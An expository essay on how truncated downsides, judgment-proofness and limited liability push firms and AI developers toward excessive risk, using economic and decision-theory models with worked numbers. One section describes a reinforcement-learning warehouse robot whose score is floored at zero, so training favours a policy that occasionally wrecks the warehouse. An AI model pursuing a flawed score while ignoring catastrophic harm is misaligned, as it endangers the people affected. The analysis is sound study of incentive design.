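# Truncated Downside and Limited Liability as Causes of Excessive Risk-Taking by AI Developers and AI Agents

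## What a truncated downside is

A truncated downside is a payoff whose losses stop at a floor, however great the harm. Someone with this payoff gets the whole gain when a gamble succeeds but bears only part of the loss when it fails, so they have a reason to take gambles that leave people as a whole worse off. A company has such a floor because it cannot pay out more than it owns. An artificial intelligence (AI) agent has one if its designers train it to raise a score that has a minimum, so that a catastrophe counts the same as an ordinary failure.

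The idea comes from the economics of accidents, and legal scholars now apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives it as one of three main reasons these companies spend too little on safety. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and argues that no AI company could pay for a disaster of that size.

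### A launch that pays only its owners

Take a developer with assets of 20 billion dollars that must decide whether to launch a new system. (The figures are illustrative, and all of them are in billions of dollars.) With probability 99% the launch gains 2. With probability 1% it causes harm of 500 to other people. The expected value of the launch is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For society as a whole, owners included, it comes to

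0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 500 = 1.98 − 5 = −3.02.

The owners do a different sum. If the disaster happens and a court orders the company to pay for all of it, the company hands over its 20 and has nothing more to give. Their expected value is

0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 20 = 1.98 − 0.2 = +1.78.

Owners who go by the average return will launch. If the harm rises to 5,000, society's average return drops to −48.02, but the owners' average return does not change.

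| Harm if the launch goes wrong | Expected value to society | Expected value to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.78 | +1.78 |
| 500 | −3.02 | +1.78 |
| 5,000 | −48.02 | +1.78 |

As long as the harm stays below 198, society also gains from the launch on average, so the owners choose rightly even though they ignore most of the damage. Above 198 they choose wrongly, and making the harm larger does not change their decision. *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Simkovic, 2018) makes the same point with a nuclear plant whose operator owns $100 million. A profit-maximizing operator has no more reason to avoid a disaster costing $120 billion than one costing $120 million. The paper also shows that the gap between the owners' average gain and society's equals the probability of the disaster times the part of the harm that the company cannot pay. Here that is 1% of 480, or 4.8, which is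 the average uncompensated loss to the launch's potential victims.

The floor also affects how much the developer spends on safety. Suppose extra testing that costs 0.5 would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The testing is worth about 4.5 to society but only about 0.2 to the owners, so they skip it. Economists call this spending the level of care. They distinguish it from the activity level, which is whether and how much a party engages in the risky activity.

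### Where a company's floor comes from

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages that a court could award. Some writers use the term only for people with no assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which presents a formal model of judgment-proof parties, uses it for anyone who falls short by any amount, so a company worth 20 billion is judgment-proof against a harm of 500 billion. When a company cannot pay its debts, a bankruptcy court divides what it owns among those it owes, and the rest of their claims go unpaid. Simkovic points out that the prospect of insolvency alone may persuade plaintiffs, courts and regulators to settle for less, even without a bankruptcy.

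Limited liability is a separate rule about whose assets can be used to pay a company's debts. It means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the simple case of a person who pays $100 for stock and risks only that $100. Even if the shareholders of the developer in the earlier example owned another 300 billion between them, the victims could not collect any of it.

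Abolishing limited liability would expose owners to larger losses, but their wealth would still limit how much they could lose. Easterbrook and Fischel likewise say that the incentive to take too much risk exists wherever a person or firm has too few assets to cover its expected liabilities.

They call that incentive moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. The term covers both insured parties, whose insurers bear the loss, and uninsured parties, whose victims do. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of whether insurers could restrain AI developers, Trout (2025) applies it to the carelessness that insurance causes. He also writes that judgment-proofness creates moral hazard by capping what a firm can lose. Friedman likewise regards judgment-proofness as moral hazard under another name.

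### Why a wider spread of outcomes becomes attractive

The owners' payoff fits in one line:

owners' payoff = max(outcome, −assets).

The "max" means the larger of the two numbers. If the outcome is +2, the owners get 2. If the outcome is −500 and the assets are 20, the larger of −500 and −20 is −20, so the owners lose 20.

A coin toss shows how a truncated downside affects a choice between gambles. Suppose the developer with assets of 20 wins or loses the same amount on the toss. If that amount is 10 or 20, the average result is zero for both society and the owners. If it is 100, society's average is still zero, but the owners win 100 half the time and lose only 20 the other half, an average gain of 40. Raising the amount from 20 to 100 adds 80 to both the possible gain and the possible loss. The owners receive all of the extra gain but bear losses only down to the floor, which they had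 already reached at 20. A wider spread gains them nothing if it stays within the floor, as in the first two cases.

In Simkovic's example, an investor with $900 million considers a venture that gains $100 million nine times in ten and loses $900 million the tenth time. Its average return is zero, both for him and for society. If the gain and the loss are both five times larger, society's average is still zero, but the investor's rises to $360 million because he can lose only $900 million of the $4.5 billion loss. If he also has limited liability, with only $100 million of his money in the company, his average rises to $440 million. The extra $80 million comes from other people, not from new wealth.

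Finance has an exact counterpart in the call option, a right to buy an asset at a fixed price. Its holder profits if the asset rises above that price and otherwise lets the option lapse, so the option gains value as the asset gets riskier. Rasmusen (2007) describes this result as well known since at least Robert Merton's work of 1973. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, apply this reasoning to companies in debt. The shareholders in effect hold an option to buy the firm back from its lenders by repaying the loan. An owner could therefore promise the lenders a safe project, take their money and switch to a risky one with the same average return, which moves wealth from them to him. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker on borrowed money with little of one's own at stake. They add that lenders who expect the switch will pay less for the company's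 bonds.

### Why the law limits liability

Lenders can protect themselves against a company's limited liability. A bank that fears default charges more interest, so the company pays in advance for the risk it takes with the bank's money. People harmed by an AI system may never have dealt with the developer, so they had no chance to charge for the risk. Most of the dispute over limited liability is about people who cannot protect themselves in this way.

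The case for limited liability is still strong. Big ventures need more capital than a handful of people can supply, and few would put $1,000 into a company they do not run if they could lose their house because of its managers' mistakes. Easterbrook and Fischel take this argument from the legal scholar Henry Manne, who held that large companies with many small shareholders could not exist without limited liability, and they add three more. Under unlimited liability, any one of the companies an investor held shares in could ruin him, so diversifying would add to his risk. Shareholders would have to monitor one another's wealth, since the richest would end up paying for the rest. And managers would turn down some uncertain projects, such as new products, that are worth undertaking on average. Limited liability therefore makes owners more willing to take good risks as well as bad ones.

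History suggests that limited liability is useful but not indispensable. Simkovic notes that American Express operated without it until the 1960s. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, shareholders of American commercial banks could owe an additional sum if their bank failed. Simkovic discusses a proposal from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann to keep limited liability for ordinary debts but make shareholders liable for accidents in proportion to their holdings. Simkovic would keep the protection and charge for it. He compares it to insurance that the law provides free, without a cap, even against risks nobody yet understands, and says no private insurer would offer such terms at any price. Easterbrook and Fischel think critics exaggerate the harm, partly because companies have their own reasons to buy insurance beyond the value of their assets.

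### The same floor in an agent's score

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. After its actions, it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, to increase its expected total reward.

A warehouse robot trained in this way might be scored each shift on the value of the goods it moves minus the damage it does, with any negative total recorded as zero. A careful policy scores 5 on every shift. A fast policy scores 10 on nine shifts out of ten, and on the tenth it wrecks the warehouse, for a true result of −1,000. With all the damage counted, the fast policy averages 9 − 100 = −91 per shift. Its recorded scores average 9, against 5 for the careful policy, so training will tend towards the fast one. The recorded scores would be the same if the true result of the wreck were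 −1,000,000, because the payoff is max(outcome, 0), which is the owners' formula with assets set to zero.

The designers set this floor, without any court or bankruptcy being involved. The robot can end up with the fast policy without representing the floor or anything about its owners' money. The designers can also lower the floor, and they would not have to count the damage in full, because with these numbers any score below −40 for a wrecked warehouse makes the careful policy better. Decision theorists treat the general case as a utility function with a lower bound.

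### Other reasons for taking the same gamble

People and machines also take bad risks when their losses have no floor. To distinguish the causes, we can suppose that the developer in the launch example has assets of 500 and must pay for all the harm it causes. Its sum then equals society's, −3.02. If the floor was the only cause of the bad decision, the developer will now cancel the launch.

A risk-seeking developer might go ahead. Being risk-seeking means preferring a gamble to a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average, and a person can have that preference while staking only their own money. Designers can also build it into an agent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers must consider limits on how risk-averse or risk-seeking their agents can be. The warehouse robot is trained on the plain average of a score that leaves out most of the damage, so it has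 no preference for risk itself. Investors are often risk-averse. Simkovic grants that a cautious person might refuse the venture worth $360 million on average because of the one-in-ten chance of losing everything. But someone who holds small stakes in many limited companies with unrelated risks has little to fear from any one of them and can judge each by its average return.

An over-optimistic developer takes too much risk because it underestimates the chance of disaster. At full liability, the launch breaks even when that chance is about 0.4%. A developer that estimates 0.1% will launch in good faith, expecting a gain of about 1.5, and will be wrong if the true figure is 1%. Increasing its liability does little good unless the prospect of paying prompts it to check its estimate, or an insurer with a better estimate sets the price of coverage. Trout lists optimism and overconfidence separately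 from judgment-proofness, and expects them to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups.

The race to be first can also lead a developer to take risks. Suppose the fully liable developer judges the danger correctly but would lose business worth 4 to a rival if it waited. Launching costs it only 3.02 on average, so it launches. Friedman treats this race as a separate problem, since each company may cut corners even if all of them would rather slow down together. He quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who said that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they were coming "whether I do it or not." That reasoning would apply even if he expected to pay for every accident.

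All four causes can operate in a company at once, and a reckless launch looks much the same whichever of them produced it. The best evidence about the floor therefore comes from cases in which the amount a party could lose changed while its temperament, beliefs and rivals stayed the same.

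## Economic models of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

In a model, an economist can vary how much a firm stands to lose while holding its temperament, beliefs and rivals fixed. Shavell did this in 1986, and later writers on judgment-proof firms have mostly started from the same model, in which one firm might cause an accident and the victims can do nothing to prevent it.

### How care falls with assets

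The model needs four quantities:

- x, the firm's level of care, measured by what it costs the firm
- p(x), the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, though each extra unit of care lowers it by less than the one before
- h, the harm if an accident happens
- y, the firm's assets

Suppose first that the law imposes strict liability, under which a firm must pay for the accidents it causes however careful it was. The best level of care for society minimizes spending on care plus average harm, x + p(x)·h. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that minimizes its average cost, would choose the same level if it could pay for the harm. If the harm h exceeds the firm's assets y, an accident costs the firm only y, so it minimizes x + p(x)·y.

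To see how much difference this makes, let p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), with harm of 500 and assets of 20, again in billions of dollars. A firm that takes no care has an accident with probability 10%, one unit of care halves that, and four units bring it down to 2%. The two totals are

society: x + 50/(1 + x)

firm: x + 2/(1 + x).

An extra unit of care is worth buying as long as it saves more than the 1 it costs. It saves society 50/(1 + x)², which falls to 1 when x is about 6.1. It saves the firm only 2/(1 + x)², which falls to 1 when x is about 0.4. The firm therefore stops at 0.4, where the probability of an accident is 7.1% instead of the 1.4% it would be at 6.1.

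| Firm's assets | Care it takes | Probability of an accident | Care plus average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 50.0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 7.1% | 35.8 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.2% | 18.0 |
| 250 | 4.0 | 2.0% | 14.0 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 1.4% | 13.1 |

With assets of 10 or less, even the first bit of care costs the firm at least as much as it saves, so it takes none. Shavell proves, without relying on this formula, that firms with few enough assets take no care and that care then rises with assets. The last column shows that a moderate shortfall does little damage in this example. A firm that could pay half the harm costs society only 0.9 more than one that could pay all of it. The damage becomes serious when assets are a small fraction of the harm, and it grows with the harm. If the accident would cost 5,000, the efficient level of care rises to 21.4, while the firm with assets of 20 stays at 0.4.

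### Activities the firm should not undertake

A firm also decides whether to engage in the activity at all. With assets of 20, it spends about 1.8 on care and the average payment to victims combined, so it will go ahead if the activity earns more than that. Even with the right amount of care, the activity costs society 13.1. If the activity earns 5, the firm expects to gain 3.2, but society loses 30.8 because the firm engages in an activity it should have avoided and then takes too little care.

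This calculation assumes that the firm collects all the benefits of what it does. Hou (2023), in *Limited Liability*, drops that assumption and finds that capping a firm's losses can benefit society. Suppose an activity is worth 8 to the firm and another 15 to its customers and workers. A firm able to pay for all the harm would face costs of 13.1 and decline, even though the activity's total value of 23 exceeds those costs. A firm with assets of 100 would face costs of only 5.3 and go ahead, and society would gain 5 even after the extra accidents. A firm with assets of 20 would also go ahead, but it would be so careless that society would lose almost 13. Benefits to outsiders can therefore justify some shortfall in assets, but not a shortfall of every size. Hou also finds that the argument weakens as competition grows, because rivals supply what one cautious firm holds back, so it supports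 limited liability for a monopoly better than for one frontier developer among several.

### Why the firm does not insure

Insurance could in principle restore the firm's incentives. If an insurer could observe the firm's care and charged a fair premium, equal to the average claim, a fully insured firm would choose the efficient level of care, since every improvement would lower its premium. It would pay 6.1 for care and 7.1 for coverage, a total of 13.1 (the parts are rounded), compared with 1.8 without insurance. Of the premium, 96% would pay for harm that the firm's assets of 20 could not cover and that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's smaller example, a person with $30,000 considers insuring against a liability of $100,000, and 70% of the premium would pay for losses that this person would not bear without insurance.

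A risk-neutral firm in this position never buys coverage. A risk-averse firm may buy it to avoid the risk of losing everything, but only if its assets are above a critical level. Below that level, the cost of covering victims' losses outweighs the benefit of protecting the firm's own assets. If insurers cannot observe care, the critical level is higher, and firms that do insure buy only partial coverage, because full coverage would leave them no reason to be careful and insurers would charge accordingly. The firms least able to pay for an accident are thus the least likely to insure against one, so Shavell and later economists studied compulsory insurance.

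### Why a negligence rule keeps more of its force

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if it took less than the required care. Suppose the courts set the requirement at the efficient level of 6.1. A firm with assets of 125 can spend 6.1 on care and owe nothing. If it ignores the requirement, its best choice is to spend 2.5 on care and pay victims 3.5 on average, so its total expected cost is almost the same. Any firm with more than 125 will therefore take full care, even if it can pay for little more than a quarter of the harm. Under strict liability, the firm with 125 would spend only 2.5 on care. The negligence rule gives it a stronger incentive because meeting the requirement removes the liability altogether, while more care under strict liability only makes the firm less likely to have to pay.

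The firm with assets of 20 still ignores the requirement, since carelessness costs it 1.8 and compliance costs 6.1. Under this formula, a firm complies only if its assets are at least a quarter of the harm, so a harm of 5,000 would require assets of 1,250. Courts must also know the efficient level of care, and Shavell assumes they do.

The rule does not correct the activity level either. Careful firms still have accidents, here costing an average of 7.1, and under a negligence rule a firm that met the requirement pays for none of them. It will undertake any activity worth more than 6.1 to it, even though the activity costs society 13.1. Shavell notes that this happens even when firms are rich enough to pay.

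### Precautions that only limit the damage

Care has so far meant making an accident less likely, but some precautions make it less severe instead. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, compare a ship's radar, which prevents collisions, with its lifeboats, which save people after one. They show that if an accident would bankrupt a firm even with lifeboats, the firm has no reason to spend money on them, because its owners lose everything either way.

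A firm may skip a worthwhile precaution even when it could afford to pay for the harm that would remain if it took the precaution. For example, suppose a disaster has a probability of 1%, and a containment measure costing 1 would reduce the harm from 500 to 50. The measure reduces expected harm by 4.5. A firm with assets of 100 that adopted it could compensate every victim in full, at an average cost of 1 for the measure plus 0.5 for compensation, or 1.5. Without the measure, the firm has a 1% chance of losing its 100, an average cost of only 1, so it does better financially by risking bankruptcy.

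Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that a firm will take the precaution only if its assets are at least the harm that would remain after the precaution, plus the cost of the precaution divided by the probability of an accident. Here that is 50 + 1/0.01 = 150. If the probability were 0.1%, the firm would need 1,050, but the precaution would then save society only 0.45 on average, less than its cost of 1. An equally effective precaution costing 0.1 would be worthwhile, and a firm would need 150 to adopt it. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also find that a firm that skips damage-limiting precautions may overspend on preventive ones. For example, it may buy too much radar because it has no lifeboats.

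### Debt and gambling for survival

Debt reduces what the owners can lose in an accident. If the firm with assets of 20 owes lenders 15, its owners can lose only 5. Even the first unit of care would then cost them more than it would save them in expected losses, so they take none.

Debt also changes which projects the owners prefer. In Jensen and Meckling's example, the owner switched to a riskier project with the same average return. Shareholders can gain even when the riskier project is worse on average, because their position resembles holding an option. Suppose a firm owes its lenders 100, due in a year. It can take a gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 100 and an 80% chance of losing 60, for an average loss of 28. The table gives the average result for shareholders and lenders at four levels of assets.

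| Assets before the gamble | Shareholders' share without it | Shareholders' average share with it | Change for shareholders | Change for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 12 | +12 | −40 |
| 110 | 10 | 22 | +12 | −40 |
| 125 | 25 | 25 | 0 | −28 |
| 200 | 100 | 72 | −28 | 0 |

The firm with assets of 60 is already insolvent. If it plays safe, the lenders take the 60 and the shareholders get nothing, so the shareholders can only gain from gambling for survival, which gives them a one-in-five chance of having 60 left over. The firm with 110 could still pay its debts, but its shareholders gamble too. Once assets reach 125, shareholders no longer gain from gambling, and those of the firm with 200 would bear the entire loss themselves.

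Now suppose that one failure in ten also causes harm of 500 to outsiders. This adds 40 to the average loss. Nothing changes for the shareholders or lenders of the firm with assets of 60, because a failed gamble leaves no money to divide.

Lenders have good reason to stop such gambles, and they may often succeed. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2012), in *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, report little evidence that distressed firms shift to riskier assets, which is consistent with creditors being able to control a troubled firm's investments if they notice the trouble in time. Financial distress also brings its own costs, such as those of restructuring, which a firm will try to avoid well before it is near default. Gilpatric and Butler, in *Debt Matters*, find that these costs can make a firm either risk-averse or risk-seeking. Shareholders of an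 indebted firm may therefore have the motive to gamble that the option argument describes, but the firm will not necessarily act on it.

Lenders are less reliable at protecting outsiders. They watch for risks to their own money, and a firm can save cash by cutting precautions that protect only outsiders. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge 2023), a study of about 350 American firms, found that the rate at which firms released water pollutants beyond their permitted limits rose by 50% as they approached bankruptcy.

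### When safety spending comes out of the victims' compensation

Several economists have found cases in which judgment-proof firms take as much care as other firms, or more. The earliest such result is in Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). Shavell treats care as effort, like attentive driving, which does not reduce the firm's assets. Beard considers care that costs money and shows that a firm facing bankruptcy may then take too much care as well as too little.

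The reason is that money spent on safety is no longer there for victims to collect. If an accident would take everything the firm has, a dollar spent on care beforehand is a dollar it would have lost anyway. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, put this into a simple version of Beard's model, in which the firm minimizes

x + p(x)·(y − x).

Each dollar of care now costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident, and the victims in effect pay the rest. A dollar of care costs the firm 93 cents if the chance of an accident is 7%, and 99.9 cents if it is one in a thousand.

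The subsidy is therefore very small for rare disasters. In the running example, it raises the care taken by the firm with assets of 20 from 0.41 to 0.45, far below the efficient level of 6.1. A firm with assets between about 499 and 506 takes too much care, but by at most 0.05. The effect can be larger for accidents that are more frequent and less harmful. If the probability of an accident were 0.9/(1 + x) and the harm 20, a firm with assets just above the harm could overspend on care by as much as 14%.

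Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest note that excessive care can occur even when an accident is very unlikely. This holds in the example, but the excess is slight and confined to firms that could pay for nearly all the harm or slightly more than all of it. Shavell reached a similar conclusion in a later article, which Trout cites in arguing that Beard's effect would not offset judgment-proofness for catastrophic risks.

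Economists also disagree about the negligence rule when care costs money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that strict liability then produces more care than negligence, the reverse of the result when care does not cost money. Miceli and Segerson find that a negligence rule still secures efficient care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. MacMinn's model uses a different negligence rule from theirs, under which a careless firm is liable only for the harm that its negligence caused. Under the ordinary rule, paying for care out of the firm's own assets raises the asset level at which the firm in the running example starts to comply only from 125 to about 128.

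### When owners dislike risk

Another exception comes from risk aversion. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) compares injurers who could not quite pay for the harm with those who could pay easily. When injurers' assets are worth less than the harm, wealthier injurers have more to lose in an accident, so care rises with assets. Once assets exceed the harm, an accident costs every injurer the same amount, and that loss matters less to richer injurers. Care can therefore fall as wealth increases further.

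Friehe gives an example with harm of 10, in which injurers with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than those with 15.6 or more. When care also costs money, Beard's effect adds to the difference. In the same example, care drops suddenly from 2.69 to 2.54 as assets pass 12.6, because from that point injurers choose to remain able to pay.

None of this helps much when a disaster would cost many times what the firm is worth. Such a firm is far down the rising part of Friehe's curve, where having less to lose always means less care. The comparison is also between people who can nearly pay for the harm and people who are richer. Friehe's risk-averse injurer fits an individual or a family-firm owner better than a company whose shareholders hold small stakes in many other companies.

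### When owners have future profits to lose

*Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017), by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, presents the exception most relevant to a valuable company. In Shavell's model, a firm can lose only its current assets. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout explains it, the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose the profits they would have earned later, whether the firm closes or its creditors take it over. Trout calls the resulting wish to stay in business a survival motive.

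Suppose the firm with assets of 20 expects future profits worth 100 to its owners today. An accident that bankrupts it then costs them 120, and in the running example they raise their care from 0.4 to 2.5. If the future profits are worth 480, the owners have 500 to lose and take exactly the efficient level of care. If the profits are worth 880, care rises to 8.5, more than a firm able to pay for the harm would take. Evans and Gilpatric use the care such a firm takes under strict liability as their benchmark for efficiency.

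This objection is more serious than Beard's because it does not weaken as accidents become rarer, though it does weaken as they become larger. The owners lose the same 900 when the company fails, whether the harm is 500 or 5,000. When the harm is 5,000, the efficient level of care is 21.4, but the owners still choose 8.5. Future profits raise the limit on the owners' losses but do not remove it. For a publicly traded company, the share price already includes the profits investors expect, so it is a better guide to what the owners could lose than the assets in the company's accounts.

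The survival motive can also reduce care, because a firm may fail from low earnings as well as from an accident, and spending on care makes low earnings more likely. Suppose the owners again have 120 at stake, and each unit of care raises the chance of running out of money by five percentage points. A unit of care then costs them 1 directly and another 6 in expected losses from failure. They cut care from 2.5 to about 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 they would choose with no future profits to protect. Evans and Gilpatric likewise find that care can exceed the efficient level when liability is the main threat to survival, but can fall below what Shavell's model predicts when poor profits are the main threat.

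When a catastrophe is rare, poor profits are often more likely to end a firm than the catastrophe is. A company that needs to raise money every year may have a one-in-ten chance of failing to do so and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster. Trout notes that studies have found less safe products and more workplace injuries at financially distressed firms, though tight budgets could explain this even if the firms were not taking risks to survive.

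Future profits have the same two-sided effect on gambling for survival. They make owners cautious when the owners expect to reach them by playing safe, but give them more reason to gamble when only a lucky risk can get them there. In the earlier example, the firm owes its lenders 100. If staying in business is worth a further 100 to its shareholders, they no longer gamble when the firm has assets of 110, because playing safe is worth 110 to them and the gamble only 42. With assets of 60, they are more eager to gamble than before, because playing safe leaves them nothing and the gamble is now worth 32 instead of 12.

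The model assumes that a firm's possible profits cluster around one likely figure. Evans and Gilpatric acknowledge that this assumption may not fit a firm making a major product launch, which could succeed or fail outright. In that case, the firm's level of care no longer rises or falls steadily with its assets, so having more assets may not make it more careful.

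## Decision theory of agents whose utility has a floor

In most of these models, the owners' losses stop because the firm's money runs out. A decision-maker's preferences can also contain a floor. Economists describe preferences over wealth with a utility function, u(w), which assigns a number to each level of wealth w. On the standard account, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. The agent has a utility floor if u(w) never drops below some fixed number, however large the loss. Wealth can stand for anything the agent wants more of, such as a training score.

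### Why a floor makes an agent seek risk somewhere

A risk-averse agent never prefers a gamble to a sure outcome equal to the gamble's average. Such an agent cannot have a floor if more wealth is always better for it and its wealth can fall without limit. The proof needs only coin tosses for a stake of 1:

1. Going from wealth 0 to wealth 1 raises the agent's utility by some amount s, which is more than zero.
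2. At wealth 0, a risk-averse agent does not prefer a coin toss to standing still. Losing 1 must therefore cost it at least as much utility as winning 1 would add, so the step down to −1 costs at least s.
3. The same reasoning applies at −1, at −2 and at every level below, so each further step down also costs at least s.
4. After n steps, utility has fallen by at least n × s. Whatever floor someone proposes, enough steps take the agent below it.

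For an agent whose utility has a floor, there must therefore be some level of wealth at which losing 1 would lower its utility by less than winning 1 would raise it. At that level, the agent prefers the coin toss to not betting. If the floor lies 50 × s below the agent's utility at wealth 0, this happens within the first 51 steps down from there.

The proof fails if wealth cannot go below zero. The function √w is risk-averse at every level of wealth from zero upwards and never falls below 0, but it gives no answer for an agent in debt. The simplest way to extend it is to treat every debt as zero wealth:

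u(w) = √max(w, 0).

Suppose an agent with this utility function has wealth of 1 and can take a gamble that leaves it with either 5 or −1,000, at even odds. Refusing gives it a utility of 1. Accepting gives it an expected utility of 0.5 × √5 + 0.5 × 0, or about 1.12, so it accepts, although its expected wealth would be −497.5.

The same agent is cautious when it can cover the possible loss. It turns down a gamble that would leave it with either 3.9 or nothing, at even odds, even though the gamble would nearly double its wealth on average. With wealth of 100, an agent with the same utility function would also refuse to toss a coin to gain 4 or lose 1,001, because its expected utility would fall from 10 to about 5.1. Someone who watched this agent only when it was rich, or only when the stakes were small, would conclude that it disliked risk.

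### Sinn's rule about blood and stones

Hans-Werner Sinn's *Kinked Utility and the Demand for Human Wealth and Liability Insurance* (1982) used a curve of this shape to analyze liability several years before Shavell published his model of judgment-proof parties. It distinguishes the wealth people would have if they bore all their losses from the wealth they end up with. Welfare systems guarantee a minimum, so the utility curve is flat below that level, where a larger loss makes no difference to the person who causes it. People can therefore be risk-averse about the wealth they end up with and still act like risk-lovers, because someone else bears the rest of the loss.

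Sinn found before Shavell that even a risk-averse person may refuse fairly priced insurance. If utility is the square root of wealth, someone with wealth of 100, a guaranteed minimum of zero and a 10% chance of owing 500 has an expected utility of 0.9 × √100 = 9, the same as having 81 for certain. They would therefore pay at most 19 for full coverage, but a fair premium is 50.

Partial coverage does not solve the problem. At a fair price, insuring up to 89% of the 500 liability would benefit only the victims, because the insured person would still end up with nothing after an accident. Sinn concludes that compulsory insurance need only cover enough to keep an accident from pushing people below the minimum. Beyond that point, people have their own reasons to buy more.

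Sinn also connects the legal floor to the psychological one. Even without a welfare system, the legal floor is at zero wealth, but it produces risk-seeking only if utility at that point is finite. With the logarithmic utility function that economists often use, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a person would never risk everything they own, whatever the prize, even though the law limits their losses. Sinn thinks utility at zero wealth is finite, partly because the economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that utility must be bounded, and partly because people seem to become more risk-averse as they age, which in Sinn's model implies a lower bound.

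*Risk Taking, Limited Liability and the Competition of Bank Regulators* (Sinn, 2001) applies the curve to a risk-neutral bank and names the effect after the proverb "You can't get blood out of a stone." The bank's owners gain from a wider spread of outcomes for the same reason the AI developer's owners do in the coin toss. If lenders cannot see what an individual bank is doing, they cannot charge it more for taking extra risk, and the bank operates with as little of its owners' money as the law allows.

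Sinn adds that a bank's possible results usually include a long, thin tail of very bad ones, and that if only part of this tail lies below zero, the bank's attitude to risk may be fairly normal. This qualification is reassuring about the bank's everyday lending, but the bank still has no reason to care how far below zero its results go in a rare disaster.

### Why theorists want bounds anyway

Many decision theorists nonetheless want utility to be bounded, partly because of the St. Petersburg paradox. A game pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1/2 to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet the mathematician Gabriel Cramer observed in 1728 that no reasonable person would pay 20 ducats to play. Valuing money by its square root or logarithm solves this version, but the mathematician Karl Menger showed in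 1934 that bigger prizes bring the paradox back for any utility function without an upper limit.

The same puzzle arises with losses. An agent whose utility has no floor would have to give up almost anything to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough harm. It would spend its time on the most extreme scenarios it could not rule out.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate policy has a problem of this kind. His "dismal theorem" starts from the fact that limited data leave us uncertain how widely future outcomes may vary. This uncertainty gives the distribution of outcomes a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises much faster, quadrupling each time consumption halves at a common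 estimate of risk aversion. Going from 20 halvings to 40 might make a disaster 32 times less likely, but it makes the extra unit about a trillion times more valuable. The expected value of passing a little more consumption to the future is therefore infinite.

Weitzman removes the infinity by setting his own floor, a level of consumption so low that it counts as death. He derives it from how much people pay to reduce their risk of dying. If a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of current consumption. Valuing the survival of civilization at 1,000 times a year's consumption per person lowers the floor to about 0.1% and makes any given chance of catastrophe matter ten times as much. Weitzman considers this better than the alternatives but not a real solution, because the answer depends on a number nobody knows.

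Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, reply that infinite expected utility contradicts the axioms of expected utility theory. If a gamble were infinitely good, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it combined with a near-certain bad outcome would beat any ordinary good outcome, which the axioms rule out. Theorists must therefore either exclude fat-tailed gambles, including those in Weitzman's model, or bound the utility function. Arrow and Priebsch choose to bound it and propose several functions with both a lower and an upper bound.

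Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the dispute and also finds that the theorem's weak point is the choice of utility function. He tries a function with an adjustable floor. Over part of the range, the value placed on future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million, which supports Weitzman's complaint. But choosing between policies is easier than valuing each one. Millner cites a result from Chichilnisky (2000), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, that with bounded utility, events of sufficiently small probability cannot change which of two options is better.

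How improbable an event must be before it can be safely ignored depends on the bounds on utility. Suppose one policy beats another by 1 unit of expected utility, and the best and worst possible outcomes are 1,000 units apart. Changing what happens in an event of probability q can move each policy's expected utility by at most 1,000 × q, so the ranking cannot change if q is below 1 in 2,000. If the outcomes are 10 million units apart, q must be below 1 in 20 million. A bound stops tiny probabilities from dominating every decision, but someone still has to decide which probabilities are small enough to ignore.

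### The price of a floor

An agent whose utility has a floor is almost indifferent between a disaster and a much larger one. Suppose a harm of h billion dollars lowers an agent's utility by 1 − e^(−h/100). A $10 billion harm lowers it by 0.095, a $500 billion harm lowers it by 0.993, and no harm can lower it by more than 1. Reducing a harm from $5,000 billion to $500 billion improves the agent's utility by less than 0.007, about as much as preventing a $0.7 billion harm. The agent would rather take a 99% chance of a $5,000 billion harm and a 1% chance of no harm than accept a certain harm of $500 billion.

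A floor on utility can even make a fat-tailed distribution more attractive than a thin-tailed one, for the same reason that shareholders gamble for survival. Millner reports calculations by the economist Robert Pindyck, who capped the value of an extra unit of consumption when consumption is very low. Depending on where he set the cap, the fat-tailed distribution could come out better.

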